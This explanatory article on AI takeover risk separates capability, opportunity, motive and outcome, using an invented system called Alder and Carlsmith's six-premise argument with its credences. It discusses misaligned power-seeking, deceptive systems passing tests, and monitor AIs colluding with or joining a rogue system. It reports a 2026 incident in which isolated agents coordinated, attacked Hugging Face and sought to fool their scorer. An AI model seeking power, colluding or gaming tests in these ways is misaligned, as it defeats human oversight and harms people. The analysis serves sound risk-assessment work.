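# AI takeover: separating capability, opportunity, motive and outcome

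## What separates being able to take over from taking over

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize power and humanity as a whole lastingly loses the power to decide its own future. People discussing how likely this is often say something like "this AI could take over", which can mean four different things. Some mean that the system would succeed if it tried. Others mean that it has the chance, because its operators have given it accounts, network connections and little supervision. Others mean that its goals would lead it to seize power if it could. Still others are predicting, in milder words, that a takeover will happen.

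Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. A test of hacking skill helps show what a system can do, and an audit of its permissions helps show what opportunities it has. Neither reveals much about what the system would choose to do. A forecast needs evidence on all three, plus a view of how people would respond.

### Terms

*Disempowerment* is an outcome in which humanity as a whole suffers a lasting loss of the power to decide its own future. A month-long blackout doesn't count because people recover from it, and the fall of one government to another doesn't count because humans still hold power afterwards. *Takeover* means only disempowerment that AI systems cause by seizing power.

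*Takeover capability* is an AI system's ability to disempower humanity if it tried, given stated resources and stated opposition. A system might be able to do this with a million copies of itself running against governments that had no warning, but not with one copy against governments that had prepared. A claim about takeover capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the resources and the opposition.

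*Opportunity* is the access, permissions and gaps in defences that a system's current situation gives it. A claim about capability, by contrast, may assume hypothetical resources.

*Motive* means goals or dispositions that would lead a system to choose to seek power when it could. It need not involve malice or any other feeling. A system pursuing an ordinary task may have a motive in this sense if more computers and less interference would help it do the task better. *Propensity* is a broader term for whatever a system tends to do in given conditions, as opposed to what it is able to do.

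An *attempt* is behaviour that a system chooses partly because it expects the behaviour to bring it power its overseers did not intend it to have. An attempt can be very small, such as an AI agent copying a password to widen its own access. But the expectation of power must be part of why the system chose the behaviour. If an administrator gives an agent too many permissions by mistake, the agent has gained power without attempting anything. *Success* means that an attempt, or many attempts together, ends in disempowerment.

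These factors enter arguments about AI risk at different steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for instance, divides the argument for risk from power-seeking AI into six premises.

### One system in three settings

An invented case shows how some of these factors can be present without the others. Suppose a company has built a system, Alder, with a known takeover capability. If Alder controlled several large data centres, it could disempower humanity if it tried, despite the defences that governments and companies now have. Suppose also that Alder has a goal that human control obstructs, and that it would seize power to reach that goal.

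At first the company runs Alder on machines with no network connection, in a guarded building where a few employees read its answers on a screen. Alder still has its capability and motive, but it lacks opportunity, apart from whatever it might achieve by talking to those employees.

The company then gives Alder broad access. Thousands of copies write and run code, manage the company's data centres and hold the passwords to its customers' systems. Nobody reads most of the logs. Alder itself has not changed, but it now has the opportunity it lacked.

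In the last setting, the access is as broad as before, but the company has trained a version of Alder that has the same skills and is content to obey. If this version noticed that it could seize a data centre, it would report the security gap and carry on with its work.

| Setting | Capability | Opportunity | Motive | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed off | Yes | Very little | Yes | No takeover while the seal holds |
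| Broad access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably an attempt, which may fail |
| Broad access, content to obey | Yes | Yes | No | No attempt |

Capability is the same in all three rows, but it can also vary independently. If the company replaced the power-seeking Alder with a much weaker predecessor that had the same goal and passwords, the predecessor would have the same motive and opportunity to take over but not the capability.

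Capability, opportunity and motive do not by themselves determine whether an AI system will attempt a takeover or succeed. A weak system might overestimate its abilities, try and fail. A stronger one might have a motive to seize power but wait because it expects better odds next year. Even a capable system that tries may lose if the people defending against it do better than the assessment of its capability assumed.

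The sealed system and the obedient one would also produce the same record of no takeover, but for different reasons, so an overseer cannot tell from that record alone which of the two is running. Connecting the sealed system to the internet would increase the danger at once, while giving the obedient system one more password would make little difference, provided that it really is obedient.

### Ability and opportunity in philosophy

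Philosophers of action have long drawn a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with the standard example of a trained tennis player. Standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet, she has the *specific ability* to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the *general ability*, because she has learned to serve and has often done it. On one account, a specific ability is a general ability plus some further condition, such as an opportunity.

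The philosopher Alfred Mele wrote in a 2003 article on agents' abilities that he is able to golf, though he has not played for years, but is not able to golf just now, because his office is too small to hold a golf course. Kittle (2022) quotes the passage in *On General and Non-General Abilities*. The two statements are consistent. Kittle observes that if they were not, there would be no way to tell a golfer who is stuck indoors from a person who never learned the game. Alder behind its seal is in the same position as Mele in his office.

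Kittle adds that a general ability is always relative to a set of hypothetical circumstances, which may or may not hold. In his example, four people can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can do it to any music. All four would keep their abilities in a silent room, where none could use them, so the differences between their abilities are not differences in opportunity. People usually leave the relevant circumstances unstated. Someone who claims to play tennis means on a proper court in decent weather. The omission is harmless there because everyone assumes the same conditions, but there is no agreed set of normal conditions for takeover, so the definition of takeover capability requires the speaker to state them.

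That definition also has the form of what philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability, which holds that a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The analysis has drawn much criticism as a general theory of ability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It is useful here because someone can claim that a system would succeed if it tried without claiming that it ever would try.

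How reliable success must be before it counts as an ability depends on the kind of ability. Mele distinguishes simple from intentional ability. A person who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, since it happened, but lacked the control that an intentional ability requires. How much control is required is contentious, and it may be a matter of degree. A system that would win one time in fifty hardly has an intentional ability to take over. It would still be a serious danger, so a yes-or-no verdict on capability can leave out important information about the probability of success.

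People's abilities likewise differ from their propensities, which are what they tend to do. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter gives examples of human dispositions that nobody would ordinarily call abilities, such as getting angry when provoked and taking on more than a fair share of departmental duties.

The fullest treatment of ability, opportunity and motive together is Austin's *Ifs and Cans* (1956), a lecture on the grammar and logic of "if" and "can". Austin says that "he can" sometimes means only that a man has the ability, sometimes only that he has the chance, and sometimes that he has both and can act here and now. A tennis player who is bad at smashes may still have had the chance to smash a lob, while a reader without a copy of *Emma* has the ability to read it but not the chance.

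Austin was replying to another philosopher, P. H. Nowell-Smith, who had started from a plausible premise. It would be odd to assert that Smith has the ability to run a mile, has the opportunity, has a preponderant motive (one that outweighs his other motives), and yet does not run. Write *A* for ability, *O* for opportunity, *M* for the preponderant motive and *D* for doing the thing. The premise is then

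not (*A* and *O* and *M* and not *D*),

from which it follows that

if *A*, then (if *O* and *M*, then *D*).

Nowell-Smith took this to show that "Smith can run a mile" simply means that Smith will run it if he has the opportunity and the motive. Austin answered that the inference runs in only one direction. *A*, *O* and *M* play the same role in the premise, so the same reasoning would prove that having an opportunity simply means that someone will act if they have the ability and the motive, and that having a motive simply means that they will act if they have the ability and the opportunity. Austin called these "fantastic suggestions". What a man would have done often depends on his motives, so a claim about his abilities cannot mean the same as a claim about what he would have done.

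The premise requires the motive to be preponderant. A system with some inclination to gain power but a stronger one to follow instructions would not attempt a takeover. Also, nobody is trying to stop Smith from running his mile, but a takeover would meet resistance. *D* therefore follows only if *A* is an ability to win against the opposition the system would really face, not just against weaker opposition assumed for a test.

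### Means, motive and opportunity in criminal cases

Criminal investigators use a similar trio. Austin mentions a list of murder suspects, all of whom could have done it and one of whom did, so the list narrows the search without identifying the killer.

In a Massachusetts case, two courts disagreed about how much motive, means and opportunity could prove. An intruder had beaten a woman nearly to death in her apartment, and a jury convicted a maintenance worker who lived two doors away. The state's highest court upheld the conviction. It found a motive in his need for money to buy drugs, an opportunity in his master key, and the means in an aluminium baseball bat, marked with his surname, that lay near the building. It also relied on behaviour that it thought showed a guilty conscience. In *O'Laughlin v. O'Brien* (2009), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit disagreed. The intruder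 had taken nothing, though there was jewellery in plain view, and other maintenance staff had master keys. A neighbour who was a carpenter had heard wood hitting wood, but the bat was metal. There was a lot of blood at the scene, yet no physical evidence tied the man to the attack. The court held that the facts supported "a reasonable speculation" that he was the attacker, but that no rational jury could have found him guilty beyond reasonable doubt.

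The court also thought the evidence of motive and means was weak in itself, so the ruling rests only partly on the gap between being able to commit a crime and committing it. *Commonwealth v. Mazza*, a 1987 Massachusetts decision, comes closer to resting on that gap alone. The defendant's presence at the scene, together with evidence of motive and a guilty conscience, was not enough for a conviction.

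Under the state's standard jury instruction, *Motive* (2022), the prosecution need not prove a motive, though jurors may count its absence in deciding whether the prosecution has proved its case. That makes sense when a crime has already happened, because the reason matters less if good evidence shows that a person did it. Courts use means, motive and opportunity to work out who committed a crime, but someone assessing a future takeover has to judge whether anyone will attempt it. With no completed act to work back from, the assessor cannot treat motive as optional in the same way.

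### Capability and intent in threat assessment

Military analysts assess future threats, commonly using two factors, capability and intent. A defence adage says that threat equals capability times intent. It appears to come from a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, to which Greenhough traces it in *The origin of threat assessment*. Singer wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent".

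Because the formula is a product, the perceived threat falls to zero if either factor does. According to Greenhough, Singer's paper concluded that states should place their weapons in the custody of the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. Greenhough argues that the Cold War threat instead went to zero because intent did, when the Soviet Union fell, without the weapons having to disappear first.

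Singer's wording is more careful than the adage. The formula multiplies two estimates to get a perceived threat, so it describes what an observer believes about a rival, and that belief can be wrong. It also has no separate term for opportunity. A state that hands its weapons to the United Nations loses access to them but still knows how to build and use them, and Singer's formula would count this as a loss of capability. For AI systems, capability and opportunity are better kept separate, since an operator can restore a system's access in an afternoon.

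A simple product also leaves out how one factor changes the other. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* combines models of how military capability develops with models of how relations between states move between friendship and hostility. These two traditions in international relations grew up separately, and the paper joins them because common sense suggests that capability and intent should strongly influence each other.

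### Where the factors interact

The same is true of AI. A more capable system can find gaps in the defences around it that a weaker one would miss, so capability enlarges opportunity. A system that weighs its chances has more reason to act when success looks likely, so capability and opportunity both affect whether a motive leads to an attempt. Overseers may also restrict a system that alarms them and give wide access to one they trust, so a system with a hidden motive could gain its opportunity by behaving well. In Alder's three settings, the factors varied independently only because the example was set up that way.

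Disempowerment also does not strictly require every factor. People might hand over one decision after another to systems that never sought power, until they could no longer take those decisions back.

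## How Carlsmith's six-premise argument divides the risk

The six premises come from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith wanted to estimate roughly how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently disempowered humanity by seeking power, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. He takes the term "existential catastrophe" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith and many of his readers could expect to be alive in 2070.

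### APS systems

The argument concerns a particular kind of AI, which Carlsmith calls an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system has three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
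- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* The model it plans with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it chooses its outputs to advance some objective. By Carlsmith's rough test, a strategically aware system has a model that would let it work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use that model when it plans.

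The definition requires little else. An APS system need not have long-term goals or plan all the time, and it may consist of many smaller systems, none of which plans by itself. It needs no particular opportunities to act in the world, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify. It also need not seek power. Planning and strategic awareness let a system recognise that power would be useful, but whether it seeks power depends on its objectives and situation. Alder, the invented system from the previous section, is an APS system in all three of its settings, including the one in which it is disposed to obey.

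### The six premises

Carlsmith argues that, by 2070:

1. People will be able to build APS systems, and to afford it.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than one trillion dollars of damage.
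5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Premises 3 to 5 concern misaligned power-seeking, meaning power-seeking that arises from problems with the systems' objectives. Each premise after the first is conditional on those before it. For example, the 40 per cent that Carlsmith gives premise 5 is his credence (his degree of belief) that disempowerment will follow if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, not his overall credence that AI will disempower humanity.

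Carlsmith did not build the premises around capability, opportunity, motive and outcome, and they match those factors only roughly.

| Premise | Credence, given earlier premises | Running product | Main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | Capability, but not takeover capability |
| 2. Strong incentives to build and deploy | 80% | 52% | Human choices, which shape opportunity |
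| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 20.8% | Motive, in the circumstances of use |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | Opportunity and attempts, with some success |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | Takeover capability and outcome |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | How bad the outcome is |

The argument has no separate premise for opportunity, which depends partly on people's reasons for deploying systems (premise 2), the inputs those systems would receive (premise 3), and the situations some of them actually encounter (premise 4).

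### Feasible systems need not be able to take over

Premise 1 is a much weaker claim than that AI will become able to take over, because an APS system need only beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power. Carlsmith set this threshold low on purpose. He wanted a level of capability that makes power-seeking worth taking seriously, and he accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

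Carlsmith gives the example of an APS system that excels at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and it seems much less dangerous. Specialized systems can still do great harm, since one skilled in biology might design a new virus. But being able to do that much harm is different from being able to disempower humanity against opposition.

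Even a system that outperformed every individual human worker might lose to a large organisation with the best available technology, which by then might include AI systems still working for humans.

The ability to disempower humanity first enters Carlsmith's argument in premise 5, together with everything else that success requires. None of his credences, including the 65 per cent for premise 1, is therefore a probability that AI will be able to take over by 2070. Premise 5 would be false if the systems were too weak, or if they were strong enough but stopped short, perhaps because their objectives were short-term and gave them no use for lasting power.

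The 40 per cent for premise 5 sets a minimum probability for capability. If AI systems disempower humanity, then they were able to, at least in the weak sense that someone who rolls a six was able to roll it. So someone who shares Carlsmith's credence should think that, if premises 1 to 4 hold, there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the systems can jointly take over, and may put the probability much higher.

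### The incentives belong to people

Premise 2 is about why companies, governments and others might want APS systems. Carlsmith expects the main incentive to be usefulness, because running a factory or a research programme seems to require planning and a broad understanding of the world. Another incentive is that training a general planner and then adapting it to particular jobs may be the most efficient way to automate them. Planning and strategic awareness may also emerge in sophisticated systems even if their developers didn't aim for either.

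Carlsmith counts all of this as incentive. In his example, if people will pay well for tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. He leaves the remaining 20 per cent for the possibility that people will automate most valuable work with specialised or modular systems that do not together amount to an APS system.

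Carlsmith also uses "incentives" for an AI system's own reasons to seek power, which he analysed further in later work. Those reasons belong to motive. Strong commercial demand for APS systems affects the danger mainly through opportunity, because it leads to more systems in more places with more access. It is not evidence that the systems would seek power.

An incentive to deploy AI systems in general is also different from a decision to deploy a misaligned one. The argument has no separate premise for that decision but includes it in premise 4, which concerns systems already in use. Carlsmith thinks a developer might deploy a misaligned system by mistake, after it has passed every test. A developer might also do so knowingly, because it would keep the profit while everyone shared the risk, or because a competitor would otherwise deploy first.

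### Alignment depends on circumstances

Premise 3 comes closest to being about motive, but it also depends on where people use a system. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it mispredicted a share price has failed, but its behaviour is not misaligned, since its objective was the one its designers intended.

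He then distinguishes two standards of alignment, which he also applies to power-seeking in particular. A system is *fully* aligned with respect to power-seeking if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in misaligned ways, and *practically* aligned if none of the inputs it will actually receive will lead it to do so. An input is information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a written prompt. Rewriting the system's internal parameters doesn't count as an input because it changes the system itself.

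Premise 3 uses the practical standard. Alder has a goal that would lead it to seize power, but it finds no opportunity to do so while it is sealed in its guarded building. It is practically aligned there as long as it does not try to manipulate the employees who read its answers. If the company connects it to customers' systems and it starts stealing passwords, it was not practically aligned for that use, even though its goal has not changed.

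Developers can therefore give a system objectives that do not lead to misaligned power-seeking on some range of inputs, and keep its inputs within that range. The wider the range, the less they need to control what the system encounters. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. His employer can pay him, keep him out of the company bank account, and rely on social and legal pressures to deter theft, without changing what he wants. But if Bob is a good enough hacker, he may get into the account anyway, so practical alignment also depends on capability.

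The distinction between the two standards helps explain why Carlsmith's estimate is only 40 per cent. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, particularly if developers keep selecting systems by their performance without understanding or directly controlling their objectives. He finds practical alignment much harder to judge. Training might remove many tendencies to seek power, and developers might keep enough control over a system's capabilities and surroundings. He would presumably put the probability that an APS system would seize power in some conceivable situation well above 40 per cent.

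The premise also compares two engineering tasks, so it could be true even if nobody ever deployed a misaligned system. The misaligned system in the comparison has to look worth deploying, which rules out the crudest failures. Carlsmith notes that if developers cannot stop house-cleaning robots from killing people's cats, few people are likely to buy them. He worries more about systems that behave well under test, either because they are deceptive or because the test never includes the kind of situation in which they would seek power.

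### From a trillion dollars to disempowerment

For premise 4 to be true, people must have deployed misaligned systems, the systems must have met situations in which they seek power, and the results must have been severe. The benchmark for severity is $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars) from all such systems combined. That is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion), which Carlsmith uses as a comparison, and about a sixteenth of one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States.

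An AI agent that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet and gets shut down by its laboratory may have attempted to gain power, but it falls far short of premise 4's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage. Carlsmith's doubts about premise 4 are mostly about scale. He expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent a trillion-dollar mistake.

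The trillion-dollar threshold measures damage rather than power, which could mislead a forecaster who applies it literally. Carlsmith observes that misaligned systems might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Such systems might control much of the economy before causing a trillion dollars of visible harm. Carlsmith introduces the figure with "say", as an illustration of high impact.

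Premise 5 requires the damage to grow until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered. Carlsmith calls the gap between this threshold and the earlier one "a very big difference". Whether the systems get that far depends on their skill, the opposition they meet, and whether people can correct the failures before they scale. By then, defenders might have better tools than they had in 2021.

Because of the words "in aggregate", premise 5 does not require any single system to rule the world. Carlsmith compares humans' position to that of chimpanzees, which lack power relative to humans even though no one person or institution governs the planet. The premise could therefore be true even if no individual AI system had takeover capability, provided that many had it jointly.

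Premise 6 is a value judgement, not a claim about how a takeover would happen. Someone could accept the first five premises and reject it, for example by thinking that the AI systems would create a good future of their own. The argument's estimate of the probability of takeover along this path is therefore the 5.4 per cent reached at premise 5.

### Multiplying the credences

Because each credence is conditional on the premises before it, their product is the probability that all six are true:

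P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith's estimates imply that APS systems become feasible in 650 of 1,000 imagined futures. In 520 of those, people also have strong incentives to build them. In 208 of those, aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. Misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage in about 135 of those and go on to disempower humanity in 54, and in 51 this is an existential catastrophe.

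The futures excluded at each premise show where Carlsmith is relatively optimistic. Of 1,000 futures, 350 are excluded because nobody can feasibly build an APS system by 2070. In another 312, APS systems are feasible and people want them, but practical alignment is not much harder than the alternative. In only about 81 do misaligned systems cause a trillion dollars of damage without disempowering humanity. The final 5 per cent alone does not show whether Carlsmith expects AI to be weak, well behaved or stopped before it disempowers humanity.

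A future could still be dangerous even if one of the six premises is false. People might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI empowering the wrong people.

He also asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to over 10 per cent. He gave no new credences for the individual premises, so readers cannot tell from the note whether he had changed his mind about capability, motive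 or outcome.

An appendix to the report compresses the argument into three premises. Carlsmith gives 65 per cent to feasibility, 35 per cent to the difficulty of alignment, and 20 per cent to misaligned systems disempowering humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5 per cent. The alignment figure falls from 40 to 35 per cent because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives, and without them a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. The shorter version requires fewer guesses, but its last premise combines the first serious damage, the eventual takeover and the judgement that takeover is catastrophic. There is a separate dispute about whether multiplying many such guesses biases the total.

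The longer version makes it easier to see where people disagree. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the six premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) that their combined credences were 80, 90 and 58 per cent for the first three premises and 25, 5 and 40 per cent for the last three. The first three multiply to about 42 per cent, twice Carlsmith's 21, but the first five multiply to about 0.5 per cent, roughly a tenth of his figure.

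The superforecasters were thus more worried than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive and be hard to align, but far less worried about what would follow. Their overall estimate was 1 per cent, compared with his original 5 per cent. Carlsmith says he moved only somewhat towards their view. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on premise 6, which he regards as largely a question of ethics.

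### Two other ways to divide the argument

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) groups Carlsmith's six premises into four parts to assess the evidence. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) keeps all six but states them unconditionally and labels each one.

| Carlsmith | Hadshar | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Preconditions: timelines, capabilities, goal-directedness, situational awareness | Possibility |
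| Premise 2 | No counterpart | Incentives |
| Premise 3 | Misalignment: specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation | Alignment Difficulty |
| Premise 4 | Power-seeking | Power Seeking |
| Premise 5 | Consequences: disempowerment | Disempowerment |
| Premise 6 | Consequences: existential catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Hadshar's version makes it easier to connect evidence to a claim. Carlsmith has one premise about alignment, whereas Hadshar separates two ways a system might acquire the wrong goal. In *specification gaming*, the system learns the goal its designers specified, but they specified it badly. For example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle and collect points, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that matches the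 intended one throughout training but diverges from it later. One agent, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, learned to go to that corner rather than to the cheese.

In 2023 Hadshar judged the evidence strong for specification gaming but speculative for goal misgeneralisation. A single credence for premise 3 does not show this difference between the two routes to a bad goal. Hadshar also judged the conceptual arguments for power-seeking strong but the empirical evidence weak.

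The four parts also separate misaligned goals from the inputs a system will receive. This isolates motive better than premise 3 does, since the sealed Alder would count as misaligned. But none of the parts deals directly with opportunity, meaning what access a system has and how well its operators restrict it.

Hadshar also gives less attention to human choice. Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will be feasible, and his second is that people will have reasons to build them. Hadshar's claim about timelines is that the relevant systems *will be developed*, which assumes that people will decide to build them.

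The preconditions also differ from the APS definition, as Hadshar acknowledges. The summary version requires systems capable enough to pose an existential risk, which is close to takeover capability and stronger than premise 1. The detailed version requires systems that perform many important tasks at or above human level, which a system could do without beating the best humans at anything. Both versions replace strategic awareness with situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both and still have little idea what it would gain by controlling a data centre.

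Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, takes the six premises from a then forthcoming text by Carlsmith, apparently *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, a condensed report written for an Oxford University Press collection. The labels make it easy to see which premise a critic disputes. A critic disputes Possibility by doubting that the technology will arrive, and Incentives by doubting that anyone able to build it will have good reason to. Someone who thinks a future without humans would be no great loss disputes Catastrophe, and may agree with Carlsmith about everything else.

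Thorstad states the premises unconditionally, which suits his purpose of sorting objections, but Carlsmith's multiplication requires conditional probabilities. Someone with Carlsmith's 2021 views should give about 5 to 7 per cent to the unconditional claim that AI power-seeking will disempower humanity by 2070, rather than the 40 per cent he gives it conditional on the earlier premises. Multiplying the lower figure by credences for those earlier premises would count the same doubts twice. Thorstad's own argument avoids this problem, but a reader who assigned probabilities to his list and multiplied them could run into it.

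The condensed wording also omits the APS definition, the trillion-dollar benchmark and the reference to the inputs a system would encounter. Without the definition, the first premise is easy to overstate. Thorstad describes the technological objection to Possibility as doubt about building systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity". That is a doubt about takeover capability, which Carlsmith's premise 1 does not require, so someone could share it and still give premise 1 a high credence.

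Thorstad distinguishes motives more finely than Carlsmith's premises do. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, and it might pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the case for disempowerment needs a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with existentially catastrophic results.

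The phrase "if they succeeded" separates motive from ability, which premise 5 combines. A system that steals a billion dollars and then stops has shown a motive for misaligned power-seeking, but not for disempowering humanity. However, Carlsmith's argument does not require any single system to have a motive that extreme. Premise 5 is about the combined effect of all such systems, so many systems that each sought a limited amount of power could together leave humanity with too little.

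## Capability: what an AI could achieve if it tried

Writers on AI risk often assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be capable of takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), considers it plausible that a clever enough AI would outmatch humanity and be "able to dominate it, if it wanted to". The words "if it wanted to" separate ability from motive. The paper then stipulates that AGI can disempower humanity, which is enough for its own argument. Determining whether a real system could do so requires answering four questions that the quoted sentence leaves open: how likely the system would be to win, how many copies of it would be running, whether other AI systems would help, and who would be defending.

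### What "able to take over" leaves open

Whether an AI counts as capable of takeover depends partly on how high its chance of success must be. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the conditional analysis of ability to AI: a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models are agents. They also note that if a model would produce hate speech in even one situation, that may be reason enough for concern. A model that would succeed at takeover in even one situation may be reason enough for concern too, because a single success would be permanent.

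In a 2025 essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking, Carlsmith calls power-seeking *easy* if it would very probably succeed and *non-easy* if its chance is lower but still not trivial, though he gives no numbers for either. He says that talk of what an AI "can do" blurs the two, as does saying that a person "could" rob the local drugstore and might get away with it. The difference also affects whether a system would try, which is a question of motive. He also distinguishes a high chance of success from having many routes to it, though he expects the two to go together. A system with one excellent route might lose its ability as soon as someone closed that route.

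What an AI could achieve also depends on its resources. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture alone. They treat its prompts, its tools and the software that turns its output into text as background conditions, which an evaluator has to specify. For takeover, the important conditions include computing power and the number of copies. The Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, had more resources and coordinated.

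Anyone making a claim about many copies has to specify whether they act together. Carlsmith counts each running copy of a model as a separate AI. Power-seeking is *unilateral* if one copy could bring about the outcome by itself, and *multilateral* if it would take several. Multilateral power-seeking is *coordinated* when the systems work together, as when an AI that should be monitoring another approves an action it recognises as dangerous. It is *uncoordinated* when they act independently. In Carlsmith's example, company A's best model turns against its overseers, people ask company B's model to help stop it, and B's model then separately turns against its own overseers.

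The claim that several AI systems could take over together needs more support than the claim that one could. To coordinate, the systems need to communicate or at least anticipate one another, and they need a reason to cooperate, such as a shared goal or a bargain. Copies of one model will probably share goals, but each copy might still seek power for itself. If the systems do not coordinate, enough of them have to act against people within a short enough time that people cannot deal with them one by one.

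Separate agents have already worked together without permission. In July 2026, 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, most of the attackers were looking for information that would help them fool the program scoring their test (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). The episode is good evidence that agents can coordinate, but little evidence of how they would fare against governments.

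Finally, whether an AI could take over depends on the defences it would face. Carlsmith's best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence, one that only just counts as vastly better than humans at everything, could break through today's defences, which would make several paths to takeover plausible. But he doesn't expect the first superintelligence to face today's defences, because somewhat weaker AI systems will exist before it, and its developers can use them to improve cybersecurity and to watch the new system. Rival projects will have powerful systems too. Carlsmith is unsure how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than people.

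For these reasons he thinks it plausible, but far from obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. He worries more that if people rely on other powerful AIs to keep one in check, those AIs might join it or stop taking instructions.

### One model under different assumptions

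Alder, the invented system from the first section, could disempower humanity if it controlled several large data centres. Suppose that those data centres could run a million copies, and that somebody knew Alder's chance of success in each of the cases below. All the numbers are made up. The last two columns show whether Alder counts as "able" under two possible standards, a 50 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance.

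| Copies of Alder | How they act | Opposition | Chance of success if they try | Able at 50%? | Able at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Alone | Today's defences | 0.0001% | No | No |
| One million | Separately | Today's defences | 2% | No | Yes |
| One million | Together | Today's defences | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| One million | Together | Defences that use other strong AIs | 5% | No | Yes |
| One million | Together, and the defenders' AIs join them | Humans without those AIs | 85% | Yes | Yes |

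The model is the same in every row. Two people who agreed on every number in the table could still disagree about whether Alder can take over.

The second row may look too low. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of taking over by itself, the chance that at least one of a million would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

But the attempts would not be independent. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, and defenders who had caught the first few attempts would know what to look for.

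The 85 per cent in the last row describes what Alder and the defenders' AIs could do jointly. Quoting it as a figure for Alder alone would credit Alder with other systems' abilities and assume that those systems would take its side.

### Why component skills are not enough

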